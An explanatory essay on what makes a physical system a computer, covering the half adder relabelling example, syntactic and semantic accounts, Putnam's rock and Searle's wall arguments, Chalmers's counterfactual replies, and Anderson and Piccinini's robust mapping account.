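# What makes a physical system a computer: formal mappings, meaning and the role of an interpreter

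## What does it mean to say that a physical system computes?

Physical computation is computation carried out by a concrete object, such as a pocket calculator, a laptop or, on a widespread view, a brain. Mathematicians have had an exact theory of computation since the 1930s, when Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined which functions a step-by-step procedure can calculate. Their theory concerns abstract objects and does not explain how to recognise a computation in silicon or nervous tissue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the relation between abstract and physical computation needs its own account.

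Philosophers have mostly offered two kinds of account of physical computation. Some hold that the formal pattern of a system's changes determines what it computes, while others hold that the system's states must also mean something. A later rival, the mechanistic account, is based on the functions of the system's parts. The dispute matters because many cognitive scientists explain thinking as computation, and nobody can test that explanation without knowing what counts as a computation in a physical system.

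### The half adder

A half adder is a small circuit that adds two binary digits. Neuroscientist Adam Shai uses one as an example in his LessWrong essay *Pondering computation in the real world*. His circuit has two toggle switches, which each set a digit to 0 or 1, and two lamps, one red and one green, which show the sum in binary. The sum needs two digits because one plus one is written 10. Suppose the green lamp shows the ones digit and the red lamp shows the twos digit.

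| First toggle | Second toggle | Red lamp | Green lamp | Red = twos, green = ones | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | off | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | off | on | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | off | on | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | on | off | 2 | 1 |

If we swap the labels without changing the circuit, green stands for the twos and red for the ones. The currents are the same as before, so setting the toggles to 0 and 1 still lights the green lamp, but we now read the answer as 2. The last column shows a different function from addition, one that doubles the sum and takes the remainder on division by 3.

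Shai compares this with a wooden machine in which marbles fall through see-saw toggles and come to rest in positions that give a binary sum. The marbles and the circuit both add, but they obey quite different equations of motion, so the computation can't simply be the equations. The lamp swap seems to change the function while the physics stays the same, which would mean that the physics alone doesn't determine the computation either. Shai tentatively suggests that computation depends on the dynamics together with an observer, who decides which physical states count as which inputs and outputs.

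The point about marbles is hard to dispute, but the inference from the lamp swap depends on the premise that relabelling the circuit changes the computation it performs. A reader replying to Shai's post denied this, arguing that the pairing of colours with numbers is arbitrary, so a red-adder and a green-adder do the same calculation. Much of the philosophical literature is about whether that reply is correct.

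### Abstract machines and mappings

An abstract machine is a computation described mathematically, as a set of states, inputs and rules for moving between states. One of the simplest has no inputs, two states (0 and 1), and a single rule, which is to switch from either state to the other. Starting from 0, it runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on indefinitely.

A small change turns the half adder into a physical version of this machine. Hold the first toggle at 1, and replace the second with a wire that feeds the green lamp's signal back in after a short delay. When the wire carries 0, the circuit adds 1 and 0, and the green signal comes on. When the wire carries 1, the circuit adds 1 and 1, the ones digit of the answer is 0, and the green signal goes off. The voltage on the wire therefore runs low, high, low, high. The usual way to draw the relation between the two is a square:

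```
machine:    s1 ────────> s2
             ^            ^
             │  mapping   │
             │            │
physics:    p1 ────────> p2
```

Along the bottom, the wire goes from physical state p1 to physical state p2. Along the top, the rule takes the machine from s1 to s2. The vertical arrows are the mapping f, which assigns physical states to states of the abstract machine. There are two routes from the bottom left corner to the top right: letting the physics run and then translating, or translating first and then applying the machine's rule. The square closes when both routes lead to the same machine state. *Computation in Context* (2024) gives the condition in nearly these terms: whenever the system is in a state p1 with f(p1) = s1, and the machine's rule leads from s1 to s2, the system must go into a state p2 with f(p2) = s2. Reading the lamps decodes physical states into machine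 states, and setting the toggles encodes machine states as physical states.

Any such mapping involves two choices, a grouping and a labelling. The grouping is the choice of which voltages count as the same, and it is needed because the voltage on the wire varies continuously while the machine has only two states. One might put everything under 1 volt in one group and everything over 4 volts in another, and ignore the voltages in between. The labelling assigns a symbol to each group, for example 0 for low and 1 for high. The opposite labelling works just as well for the two-state machine, since 1, 0, 1, 0 obeys the same rule. With the lamps, however, swapping the labels 1 and 2 while keeping the same grouping (green alone, red alone, neither) makes the difference between adding and not adding.

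A physical system implements an abstract machine when it really carries out the machine's computation, but it is hard to say what "really" requires. If it is enough that the system's physical states can be mapped onto the machine's states so that their transitions match, even a rock warming in the sun may compute a great deal. The philosopher Mark Sprevak observes that researchers throughout cognitive science rely on the notion of implementation but seldom explain it, and he asks whether implementation is an objective fact or depends on the observer.

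A state can also have content, which is what it represents. The green lamp shining alone gives the symbol 01, the symbol stands for the number one, and the number may stand for one sheep in a pen. An interpreter is whoever or whatever assigns symbols to physical states or content to symbols. These two steps are easy to confuse, but they are distinct, since the same content can go with different symbols. Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, writes one sum as 3 + 2 = 5, as III + II = V and as rows of dots.

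The lamp swap is ambiguous in this way. It can be described as a purely formal change, in which the lit green lamp goes from being the symbol 01 to being the symbol 10. It can also be described as a change of meaning, in which the symbol is the same pair of marks, now read from the other end, and only its content changes, from one to two. The wiring fits both descriptions equally well, so anyone who uses the example to argue for an approach should say which description they are using.

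### The syntactic approach

On the syntactic approach, formal relations between a system's states determine whether it computes and what it computes, regardless of what those states mean. The marble machine is the strongest example in favor of this approach, because marbles and transistors can do the same sum if the same pattern leads from their inputs to their outputs, whatever they are made of and whatever anyone takes them to represent. Another reader of Shai's post held that the adder adds whether or not anybody treats its inputs as numbers, since its parts are coupled so that the same input reliably gives the same output. On this view, representation comes from how people use a computation.

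A Turing machine reads, writes and erases marks on a tape by following a finite list of instructions, none of which refers to what the marks stand for. In 1933 the logician Kurt Gödel described computation procedures as "purely formal", meaning that they refer to the outward structure of formulas and could be followed by someone who knew no mathematics.

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, quotes that description and thinks it answers a different question. Gödel wanted to separate mechanical calculation from the insight of a mathematician, who does attend to meaning. For physical objects, the question is how computing differs from processes like digestion or a hurricane, which also proceed without regard to meaning. That feature therefore can't distinguish a calculator from a stomach. This seems right, but it supports the semantic view less than it might appear to, because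 it shows that something else must distinguish the calculator without showing that it is meaning.

What a machine computes also looks like an objective fact that people can discover and get wrong. Buyers pay more for a more powerful computer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that anyone who was sold an ordinary rock as a computer should probably get their money back. If the computation were up to the reader's choice of labels, the customer would seem to have no grounds for complaint. Shagrir believes that one can give up a strong form of objectivity and still hold that scientists discover the computational properties of things. The half adder suggests how this might work, since once somebody has fixed the labels, whether the table matches addition no longer depends on anyone's choice.

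Writers use the word "syntactic" in two senses. In the broad sense, it covers any formal pattern in a system's states. *Implementation as Resemblance* (2020) uses it this way, for the patterns or regularities that a device's states and components exhibit. In the narrow sense, it means structure like that of a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia reserves the name "syntactic account" for the view that computing is the manipulation of language-like structures, and attributes the main version to the philosopher Stephen Stich (1983). Roughly, Stich requires a grammar that builds complex types from a finite stock of primitive ones, a mapping from the behaviourally relevant physical states to those types, and a theory that explains the system's behaviour by formal relations between the types.

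The narrow view seems too strict, because a half adder has no real grammar and computers can work on plain strings of letters. This objection doesn't apply to the broad view. Williams reports that Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who argued that thinking is computation in a language-like medium, also saw no reason to take "formal" to mean "syntactic", since formal processes might operate on representations that have no syntax. From here on, "syntactic approach" has the broad sense.

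### The semantic approach

The semantic approach holds that a system computes only if its states represent something, or that what they represent helps determine which computation it performs. Fodor gave the view its slogan, "no computation without representation". The approach draws on the fact that people use computers to find things out, so they care about what the outputs represent rather than the physical outputs themselves.

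Shai describes a pupil called Isaac who has to plot the solution of a differential equation for homework. Instead of doing the algebra, Isaac throws an apple straight up at 15 metres per second a thousand times, measures its height at a different moment on each throw, and draws a curve through the points. The curve is close to a parabola and earns full marks. Did anything integrate the equation, and if so, was it Isaac or the apple? An apple thrown in play moves in the same way, and few people would say that it does calculus. The one obvious difference is that Isaac takes the heights to stand for values of the solution.

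The other intuition is that some things do not compute. A stomach has inputs and outputs and passes through orderly states between them, so an observer could map those states onto the states of a formal computation, but hardly anyone calls a stomach a computer. Shagrir's explanation is that laptops, smartphones and nervous systems have semantic properties, while stomachs, hurricanes and rocks have none. Terrence Sejnowski, Christof Koch and Patricia Churchland made a similar distinction in 1988, when they wrote that a computational explanation of the brain, unlike a mechanical one, refers to the information content of its signals.

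Shagrir acknowledges that the account one ends up with depends heavily on which things one first lists as computing and as non-computing, and he starts with the nervous system on the computing list. Someone who doubts that brains compute will want an argument for that. Intuitions also differ about what belongs on the non-computing list. The online notebook *When Do Physical Systems Compute?* (2022) starts from a very liberal use of "computation" for physical processes, though even there the idea that planets compute their orbits sounds odd.

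### Computing and being modelled by a computer

Some of the oddness comes from confusing a system that computes with one that a computer can simulate, which both approaches are meant to avoid. Forecasters run programs whose states track the pressure, temperature and wind of the atmosphere, but it doesn't follow from the program computing that the atmosphere does too.

The phrase "computational science" does not distinguish between using computers to study a system and studying a system that itself computes. Shagrir points out that computational astrophysicists use computers to study the heavens but never describe the heavens as computing, whereas neuroscientists say both that they use computers to study the nervous system and that it computes, sometimes within a few lines. The introduction to a 2006 special issue of *Science* on computational neuroscience first describes the field as the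 use of models and simulations to study the nervous system, then immediately refers to the "computations of single neurons". *Computation in Context* separates a narrow sense of "computational model", in which the modelled system computes, from a broad sense, in which the scientist merely uses computational techniques.

Being simulated is easily confused with computing because a good simulation comes with a mapping. Suppose a weather program's states track the atmosphere's from hour to hour. Then mapping the air's current state to a program state and applying the program's rules gives, at least approximately, the same result as letting the air change and mapping its new state. This match alone does not distinguish a system that computes from one that someone has modelled well. A defender of the syntactic approach must therefore add a condition or accept that the weather computes.

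### Whether a system computes, and what

*Implementation as Resemblance* separates two questions that a theory of physical computation has to answer. The first is whether a given system computes at all, as a laptop does and a rock seems not to. The second is which computation it performs. Two laptops may be performing different mathematical operations, and a theory should explain what that difference consists in.

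The stomach example tests whether a system computes at all. The lamp swap tests only which computation a system performs, since nobody doubts that the half adder computes something both before and after the swap. One could consistently hold that form determines whether a thing is a computer and that meaning helps determine what it computes.

Williams argues that semantic and non-semantic theories are mostly not rivals. Non-semantic theories explain how an abstract structure relates to a physical system, and semantic theories explain what the system computes. Williams thinks they look like rivals because philosophers have framed the debate around what distinguishes computers from everything else. The project began with the thought that people only interpret systems they already know to be computers.

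That fits the half adder well but the brain rather badly, because people disagree about whether the brain computes. Wolpert and Korbel (2025) observe in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* that when engineers have built a system to compute, its construction lets us identify which aspects of its behaviour correspond to the computation. Nobody drew the square for a brain in advance, so anyone who draws it now has many mappings to choose from.

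## Is a mapping between states enough?

The simplest theory of implementation accepts every one of these mappings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed it in the 1960s, and it now goes by the name of the simple mapping account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, a physical system S performs a computation C just in case two conditions hold:

1. There is a mapping from the physical states of S, or from some selection or grouping of them, to the states of C.
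2. The square of physical and machine states closes for every rule of C. Where a rule leads from s1 to s2, this means that if S enters a state assigned to s1, its next state is one assigned to s2.

*Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account* (Schweizer, 2019) defends the mapping account partly on the grounds that it adds nothing to the mathematics of computation. Computer scientists model ticket machines and traffic lights as abstract machines without asking what their designers intended or what happens inside them.

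However, the two conditions are weaker than they look. Condition 1 requires only that some mapping exists, so we can group and label the physical states however we like. The "if" in condition 2 is a material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the condition covers only what the system does, not what it would have done. If the system never enters a state that maps onto s1, the condition holds for s1 automatically.

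### The rock in the morning sun

The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with a rock that lies in the sun early in the day and warms from temperature T to T+1, then T+2, then T+3. Take the two-state machine that always switches to its other state, which amounts to a NOT gate whose output feeds back into its input. Now map the temperatures as follows:

| Temperature of the rock | T | T+1 | T+2 | T+3 |
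|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the machine | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each time the rock left a state that maps onto 0, it entered one that maps onto 1, and vice versa. So on the simple mapping account, the rock has run the same machine as the half adder with the delayed wire. Nothing favours this machine over others. If we map the same temperatures to 0, 1, 2 and 0 instead, the rock has run a machine that counts in a cycle of three.

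### Putnam's proof

By 1988 Putnam had turned against the idea that the mind is a kind of program, and he used examples like the rock to attack it. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* he argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with finitely many states. An open system, such as a rock, is one affected by its surroundings.

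The proof depends mainly on a premise about physics, that an ordinary system is never in the same maximal state twice. A maximal state is the system's total physical condition in perfect detail. Putnam's reason was that light and gravity from natural clocks reach every such system, so something in it is always registering the time. Given that premise, the proof goes like this:

1. Choose a stretch of time, such as 12:00 to 12:07, and cut it into seven intervals of a minute each.
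2. For each minute, collect all the maximal states that the rock passes through, and call the collections s1, s2 and so on up to s7. Since the rock never repeats a maximal state, no two collections overlap.
3. Choose an automaton and write down the run it should produce. For a machine that switches between A and B, seven steps give ABABABA.
4. Define a physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and a physical state b as "s2 or s4 or s6".
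5. Map a to A and b to B. Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which is the run we wanted.

Only the definitions in step 4 depend on the choice of automaton. For a word processor, one would write down a much longer run, divide the time into more intervals, and add the rock's state in each interval to the "or" list for the machine state at that step. Putnam also argued that being in state a really causes the rock to go into state b. A mathematically omniscient being who knew the rock's state at one moment, and everything that acted on its surface afterwards, could work out that b would follow.

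*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) does not rely on the common objection that a and b are not proper physical states. Chalmers knows of no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support this objection, and he thinks the line must be objective if having a mind is to be an objective matter. He also rejects the objection that Putnam's states change with time. The clock is used only to pick out regions of the space of possible conditions, and those regions stay the same over time.

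*Computation in Context* reaches Putnam's conclusion with a shorter argument. If a rock has at least as many states as the machine, one can pair each machine state with a different rock state, then define a "transition" between two rock states wherever the machine has one between their partners. This guarantees a match, but it doesn't show that the rock actually makes those transitions, which is what condition 2 is about. Putnam's version is more convincing on this point because it takes the rock's states in the order in which they occur.

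Putnam made a more limited claim about automata that take inputs and give outputs, since a rock that receives no suitable inputs can't respond to them. He claimed that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has them. Chalmers compares a machine that answers 0 to every number with one that works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 in either case. The two machines behave the same way, so even this claim implies that anything that implements the first also implements the second.

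### Searle's wall

The philosopher John Searle similarly claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs. Searle gave no proof, but the philosopher Jack Copeland supplied one in 1996.

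In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Scheutz describes Copeland's construction. Somebody runs WordStar on a real computer and records the contents of every register (a small store inside the processor) at every step, then labels parts of the wall, moment by moment, with the contents of the corresponding registers. Putnam's proof treats the rock's condition as a single undivided state, whereas here many parts of the wall represent many registers. Shagrir notes that the registers may occupy different parts of the wall at different times, so a suitable labelling is always available.

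Copeland rejected the conclusion of his own proof. He objected that the labelling can be done only after a real computer has done all the computing. He also objected that the labelling covers only the period of the recording and implies nothing about what the wall would have done if somebody had pressed a different key. The first objection raises the question of how complex a mapping may be, but most replies to Putnam and Searle develop the point about the different key.

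Scheutz tries to answer Copeland's objection with a version of Putnam's proof for automata with inputs. He treats the boundary of the wall as its keyboard, so whatever happens there during the fifth interval counts as the fifth input. He argues that the labelling exists only for the inputs that actually arrive, so the demand about other inputs is vacuously satisfied. This looks more like a restatement of Copeland's objection than an answer to it, because the wall has no response to a different key if nobody has specified which condition of the boundary would count as pressing it.

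If the proofs succeeded, they would undermine some explanations of how computers behave. *Computation in Context* describes a laptop that takes time proportional to n² to sort a list of n numbers. It is slow because it runs selection sort instead of the faster mergesort. But if every object runs every program, the laptop is also running mergesort, and we can no longer explain why it is slow. Engineers also work hard to find efficient algorithms and build machines that run them, which would be odd if any rock already ran them all.

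### Three stronger conditions

The usual fix is to strengthen condition 2 so that a sequence of physical transitions that merely happened to occur no longer satisfies it. Philosophers have proposed three main ways to do this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia applies each to the rock.

| Condition | What it adds | Why the rock fails |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | If the system were in a state that maps onto s1, it would go into one that maps onto s2 | At temperature T in the evening, the rock would cool |
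| Causal | Being in the state that maps onto s1 causes the system to go into one that maps onto s2 | The sun warms the rock; being at T does not |
| Dispositional | The system has a disposition to go from the one state to the other, and the transition manifests it | A rock at T has no tendency of its own to reach T+1 |

The half adder with the delayed wire passes all three tests. If the voltage on the wire is low, the circuit drives it high, and it would do so at any time of day and whatever had made the voltage low.

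Suppose the rock is in an oven whose controller keeps raising the temperature by one degree a minute. If the rock were at T, it would go to T+1, so it meets the counterfactual condition. It still seems to fail the causal and dispositional conditions, because the heating comes from the oven. But we can also treat the rock and the oven together as the system. That larger system has a disposition to go from each temperature to the next, so it passes every test in the table. It is in effect a clock, and clocks are a serious problem for this kind of repair.

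Schweizer thinks the causal condition is a mistake in any case. He considers a person who carries out a Turing machine's instructions with pencil and paper, drawing the tape afresh at each step. This was Turing's own model of computing, yet none of the drawings causes the next one. The person gets from one drawing to the next by understanding the rules and choosing to follow them, and nobody expects the causes of that understanding and choice to mirror the machine's table of instructions.

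I think the example shows less than this. A drawing can cause the next drawing through the person who reads it, and if the tape had shown a 0 instead of a 1, a careful clerk would have drawn something else. The causal condition therefore holds if the clerk is part of the system. Schweizer's other example is harder for the causal account. He types the same series of tapes into a document and counts this as a computation too, though many people would call it a record of one.

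### Chalmers's reply to Putnam

Chalmers combines the counterfactual and causal conditions. He requires what he calls strong conditionals: if the system is in a state that maps onto s1, however it got there, this must cause it to enter a state that maps onto s2. Putnam's rock fails this requirement in two ways.

The first problem is that the rock's transitions are unreliable. The rock went from a to b in the exact conditions of that day, and if a cloud had passed at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state on neither list. Putnam's omniscient being can predict b only because Putnam lets it know everything that will act on the rock during the next minute. Chalmers regards this as illegitimate. With that much information, it is not surprising that one can work out the rock's state during that minute.

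Putnam's construction also fails to account for transitions that never took place. Suppose the automaton has the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → C. The run ABABABA never reaches C or D, so the construction gives them no physical states. It matches only a trace, the series of states that a machine goes through on one run. Chalmers's definition requires physical states for every state of the machine and a strong conditional for every rule.

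Putnam had anticipated an objection of this kind. He replied that claims about what would have happened depend on how similar one possible world is to another, and that similarity is even vaguer than implementation. This reply has some force against theories that define causation in terms of the most similar world in which the cause is absent. But Chalmers's conditionals have to hold in all or nearly all situations, as a law of gravity does, so they don't involve similarity.

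#### The clock and the dial

Chalmers then shows that a rock would meet his own conditions if it had a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial is any part that can be in many different states and stays in the one it is in. He thinks most physical systems contain both. In a rock, a regular process such as radioactive decay might serve as the clock, and marks on the surface as the dial.

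For the machine with the four states A, B, C and D, the mapping looks like this:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dial at 1** | A | B | A | B |
| **Dial at 2** | C | D | C | D |

If the dial stands at 1, the system runs ABAB, but it would have run CDCD if the dial had stood at 2. The system now satisfies a strong conditional for every rule of the machine, including the rules that the actual run never used. A machine with more separate runs only needs a dial with more settings. The last clock state would have no successor, so Chalmers supposes that the clock never stops. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs, so Putnam's result holds almost unchanged.

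Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong thing to look at. Each of their states has only one successor, so each run follows a single path that eventually loops, and computer scientists rarely use such automata. This is reasonable up to a point, but it concedes a lot, because the two-state machine in this section is an automaton without inputs, and people do build circuits that run it.

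#### Adding inputs

Inputs allow a machine to branch. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, borrows an example from Turing, a wheel with three positions that clicks on to the next position every second unless someone applies a brake. A lamp lights when the wheel stops at position 3. The next state depends on the present position and on the brake:

| | At position 1 | At position 2 | At position 3 |
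|---|---|---|---|
| **Brake off** | goes to 2 | goes to 3 | goes to 1 |
| **Brake on** | stays at 1 | stays at 2 | stays at 3 |

A clock can't implement this, because it moves on regardless of the brake. But Chalmers found that a simple record of the inputs can. Imagine a device that adds a pebble to a row every second, white if the brake is off and black if it is on. If the wheel starts at position 1, we can map the row "white, white" to position 3, the row "white, black" to position 2, and so on for every possible row. Each sequence of inputs produces a different row, so no row has to map to two positions. Whatever the brake does next, the new row maps to the correct next position.

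Chalmers calls such a record an input memory. A system with an input memory, a dial and the right outputs implements every automaton that has those outputs for those inputs, and all the strong conditionals hold. So the machine that always answers 0 also counts as testing for primes if someone attaches a dial and a row of pebbles to it. Chalmers finds this quite counterintuitive and considers requiring that the states be causally relevant to the output, which would exclude the pebbles. But that might also exclude a machine that really tests for primes but always prints 0, because its calculations don't affect what it prints.

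#### Machines whose states have parts

His solution is to change the abstract machine. In the automata considered so far, states have no inner structure. A combinatorial-state automaton, which I will call a structured automaton, has states made up of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each component can take several values, like a square on a Turing machine's tape, and its next value depends on the previous values of the components and on the inputs. To implement such a machine, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the strong conditionals must hold for every combination of component values.

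A structured automaton can't compute anything that an ordinary finite automaton can't. It is just much harder to implement, and a two-digit binary counter is enough to show why. The counter runs 00, 01, 10, 11 and then returns to 00. Put the rock back in its oven, so that it warms reliably by a degree a minute, and let the top half stand for the left digit and the bottom half for the right digit:

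| Temperature | T | T+1 | T+2 | T+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half (left digit) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom half (right digit) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rock appears to count as long as its two halves warm together, but they are separate regions and could differ in temperature. If the top half were at T+2 and the bottom half at T+1, the rock's state would map onto 11, and the counter should go to 00 next. If we ignore any heat passing between the halves, a minute later they would be at T+3 and T+2, which maps onto 10. The rock is therefore not a counter under this mapping, however reliable the oven is.

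Input memories don't easily solve this problem. If each region keeps only its own record, it has no information about the other regions, and the mapping fails for new combinations just as it did for the two halves of the rock. The only solution Chalmers found is for every region to copy the complete records of all the regions at every step. With three regions, the records triple in length at each step and are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length after 100 steps, so no physical system could keep this up for long.

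Chalmers admits that his definition would still, in principle, count an impossibly large system of this kind as an implementation, which he thinks it shouldn't. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open. He also worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict, because computers with virtual memory move their data around and a component may have no fixed place. But some such requirement is necessary, because if any feature of the whole system could serve as a component, any system that implemented the corresponding automaton without parts would also implement the structured one.

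The reply works against the rock, and very probably against Searle's wall. Shagrir, who criticizes Chalmers on other points, agrees in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that few physical systems implement a very complex structured automaton. He adds that the conditions on transitions leave people free to group physical states as they wish. Scheutz argued in later work that this freedom allows Putnam's result to hold again, and that even a rock might implement a complex structured automaton if we may group its quantum states without limit. To prevent this, he proposed taking the grouping from an established physical theory, such as electric circuit theory.

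### Do the unused branches matter?

Bishop objects to the strong conditionals for a different reason. Suppose we already know what inputs the wheel will receive. If the brake is off for seven seconds and the wheel starts at position 1, it goes through 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1. With the inputs fixed, the sequence has no branches, so the machine becomes an automaton without inputs, which Putnam's construction can match. The transitions for "brake on" are still in the table, but the wheel never makes them, and Bishop asks why they should make any difference to what the wheel is doing now.

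Bishop imagines a robot with a red square fixed in front of its camera. It runs a program with branches and keeps reporting the colour of the square. An engineer removes, one by one, the branches that the robot doesn't use with this input. By the end the robot can only report red, but the steps it actually takes have never changed. Bishop's argument is about consciousness, and he finds it absurd that deleting code the robot never executes could change what it experiences.

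Chalmers objected that the robot at the end of this process is no longer sensitive to its input and behaves like a clockwork toy. Bishop answers that losing sensitivity can't be what matters. If the link between the original robot's camera and its image store were damaged, a red square could stay in the store permanently, and the robot would then report red whatever was in front of it.

The comparison doesn't quite work, because a robot with a broken camera link still has all its program's branches and would report another colour if the stored image changed. Chalmers makes this point about people who can neither see nor hear. Their brains would still respond to stimulation of the optic nerve, so the boundary at which inputs arrive has only moved inward. Bishop's engineer, by contrast, removes the capacity to respond from every part of the system.

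Suppose an engineer fixes both toggles of the half adder at 1, so that the answer is 2, and removes every part of the circuit that this sum doesn't need. This leaves a red lamp that is always on. The lamp gives the right answer for addition, but it would also be right if the task were to double the product of the two digits. The two functions agree when both digits are 1 and disagree when only one of them is. Only the responses the circuit would have given to other inputs can distinguish the two functions, and the engineer removed the parts that would have produced them. So the unused branches matter to which function a device computes, even if they turn out not to matter to experience.

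Bishop's argument also has a gap at the end. The robot without its unused branches of code is still a machine whose parts act on one another from step to step. Replacing it with a rock and a mapping is a further change, which removing unused code does not justify.

Schweizer would resist this conclusion. He distinguishes performing a computation, which is a particular series of events, from fully implementing an abstract machine, which also depends on what the system would have done in other runs. He thinks counterfactuals can't mark a sharp boundary, because no physical device supports all of them. For example, a pocket calculator limited to six digits can't add a million to a million. If it still counts as an adder, then a device needn't get every sum right, and it is unclear how many it must get right. A single run on one input is then the smallest case of a device that performs only some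 of the sums.

No device fully implements a machine with unlimited inputs, but we can describe the calculator as a complete implementation of a smaller machine that adds whole numbers from 0 to 999,999. That covers a trillion pairs of inputs, whereas the lamp that is always on covers one. Schweizer has a better argument, based on a later paper by Bishop, from 2009, which he reports as extending Putnam's strategy to any finite set of counterfactuals specified in advance. The row of pebbles already suggested this. Requiring a system to satisfy counterfactuals rules out the bare rock, but someone who may group physical states in any way can satisfy a great many counterfactuals with very simple equipment.

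### The robust mapping account

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini try to deal with grouping directly in their book *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). Their robust mapping account has three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out roughly as follows:

1. For every value of every variable in the computation, some part of the physical system has states that map onto it.
2. If p1 maps onto s1 and p2 maps onto s2, the physical transition from p1 to p2 must map onto the computational transition from s1 to s2.
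3. Each physical state that maps onto a computational state must be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as that computational state is.

In *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini call the third condition physical-computational equivalence and treat it as the central one. It is meant to determine which physical states one may legitimately group together.

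The rock in the sun seems to meet the first two conditions, at least for that morning. It has temperatures for 0 and for 1, and its warming from each temperature to the next maps onto the right transition. But it fails the third, because its temperature contains information about the computation that the symbol 0 does not. If you know only that the machine is in state 0, you can infer that 1 comes next, but you can't tell whether this is the first 0 of the run or the second. If you know that the rock is at T+2, you can tell that it is the second, so T and T+2 don't belong in the same group.

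In the half adder, by contrast, two slightly different high voltages on the wire both map onto 1, and knowing which one is present doesn't normally help anyone work out how far the run has got.

The same reasoning rules out the constructions that caused problems for Chalmers. In a system with a clock and a dial, the step number can be read from the clock state but not from the machine state A. The whole history of the brake can be read from a row of pebbles, but almost none of it from the position of the wheel. Kersten (2026), in the book review *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that Anderson and Piccinini reject a construction of this type for the same reason. It meets the first two conditions but violates the third, so they class it as a "weak" computational description. They call a description "robust" if it meets all three, and "strong"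 if an agent could also use the system to compute.

This seems to be the best of the repairs, because it gives a reason to reject Putnam's long "or" lists without appealing to natural states. But if Putnam was right that ordinary systems never repeat a maximal state, then laptops don't either, and a laptop's total state would always be enough to identify which step it had reached. The third condition can therefore apply only to less detailed states of particular parts, such as the voltage on one wire. Even then, if the battery slowly ran down, each high voltage would be a little lower than the last, and an exact reading would be enough to identify the step. A defender of the account presumably has to say how much detail to ignore.

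Some philosophers doubt that any single test is necessary. In *Computation in Context*, André Curtis-Trudel compares computing with counting, using an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. The same pile of playing cards is fifty-two cards or one pack, depending on what we are counting. We don't conclude that counting is trivial, because the context usually settles which we mean. *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, a reply to Anderson and Piccinini's book, applies the same idea. It recommends asking which computational descriptions best serve science, and on that view the mapping for the rock is true but of no use.

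### What the repairs leave in place

The counterfactual, causal and dispositional conditions exclude most of the computations that Putnam and Searle ascribed to rocks and walls. But every physical system still satisfies these conditions under some mapping, so even a rock computes something, contrary to the ordinary belief that it doesn't. Chalmers accepts this, because every system implements an automaton with one state and most implement one with two. He doesn't see it as a problem, since very few systems implement a complicated automaton, and a brain or a laptop can still differ from a rock in which automata it implements.

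Anderson and Piccinini go further and say that their account also rules out limited pancomputationalism, the view that everything computes something. It may well rule out many computations that other accounts would allow, but a flat stone with paint on one face seems to meet all three of its conditions. Suppose the stone lies on a table and turning it over counts as an input. Turning it puts the painted face down if it was up and up if it was down, so the stone behaves like a toggle switch. This would happen on any day and whoever turned the stone, and the exact angle at which it lies adds no information about the sequence beyond "up" or "down".

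## How much of the computing can the mapping itself do?

A decoder can do all the computing that seems to be done by the system whose output it reads. Suppose somebody puts a slip of paper with 91 written on it into a box that does nothing, and takes it out a minute later. A decoder then reads the slip as "7 × 13". It reads 221 as "13 × 17" and finds the prime factors of any other number just as well. Anyone who sees only the number that went in and the decoded answer will think the box did the factoring.

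The stronger conditions on mappings do little to exclude this box. The counterfactuals hold, because if the slip had carried a different number, the answer would have been that number's factors. The box may also pass Anderson and Piccinini's test of equal information if the factorisation counts as a single state, because 91 and 7 × 13 each determine the other. None of these conditions limits how much computing it takes to get from a physical state to its assigned machine state. Copeland came close to this point when he objected that nobody could label Searle's wall until a real computer had run the word processor.

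### A definition of emulation

Wolpert and Korbel offer a definition that is precise enough to show where the work can hide. They treat the physical system and the abstract machine alike, as "dynamic systems", each with a set of states, a set of times and a rule for how states change. Their symbols are as follows:

- X is the set of physical states, and x is any one of them.
- T is the set of times, with t for an earlier time and t′ for a later one.
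- f(t, t′, x) is the physical state at t′ of a system that was in state x at t.
- Y, y and g are the counterparts of X, x and f for the abstract machine.
- φ is the encoding, and φ(y) is the set of physical states that stand for the machine state y. The sets for different machine states never overlap, so we can also run φ backwards, which gives the decoding φ⁻¹.

The physical system emulates the machine if the following holds for every machine state and every pair of times:

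```
f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y))
```

On the left, we take all the physical states that stand for y and let the physics run from t to t′. On the right, we let the machine run on y first, then take all the physical states that stand for the result. The symbol ⊆ means that the set on the right contains everything on the left. This is the square from the start of the report with its vertical arrows pointing down instead of up.

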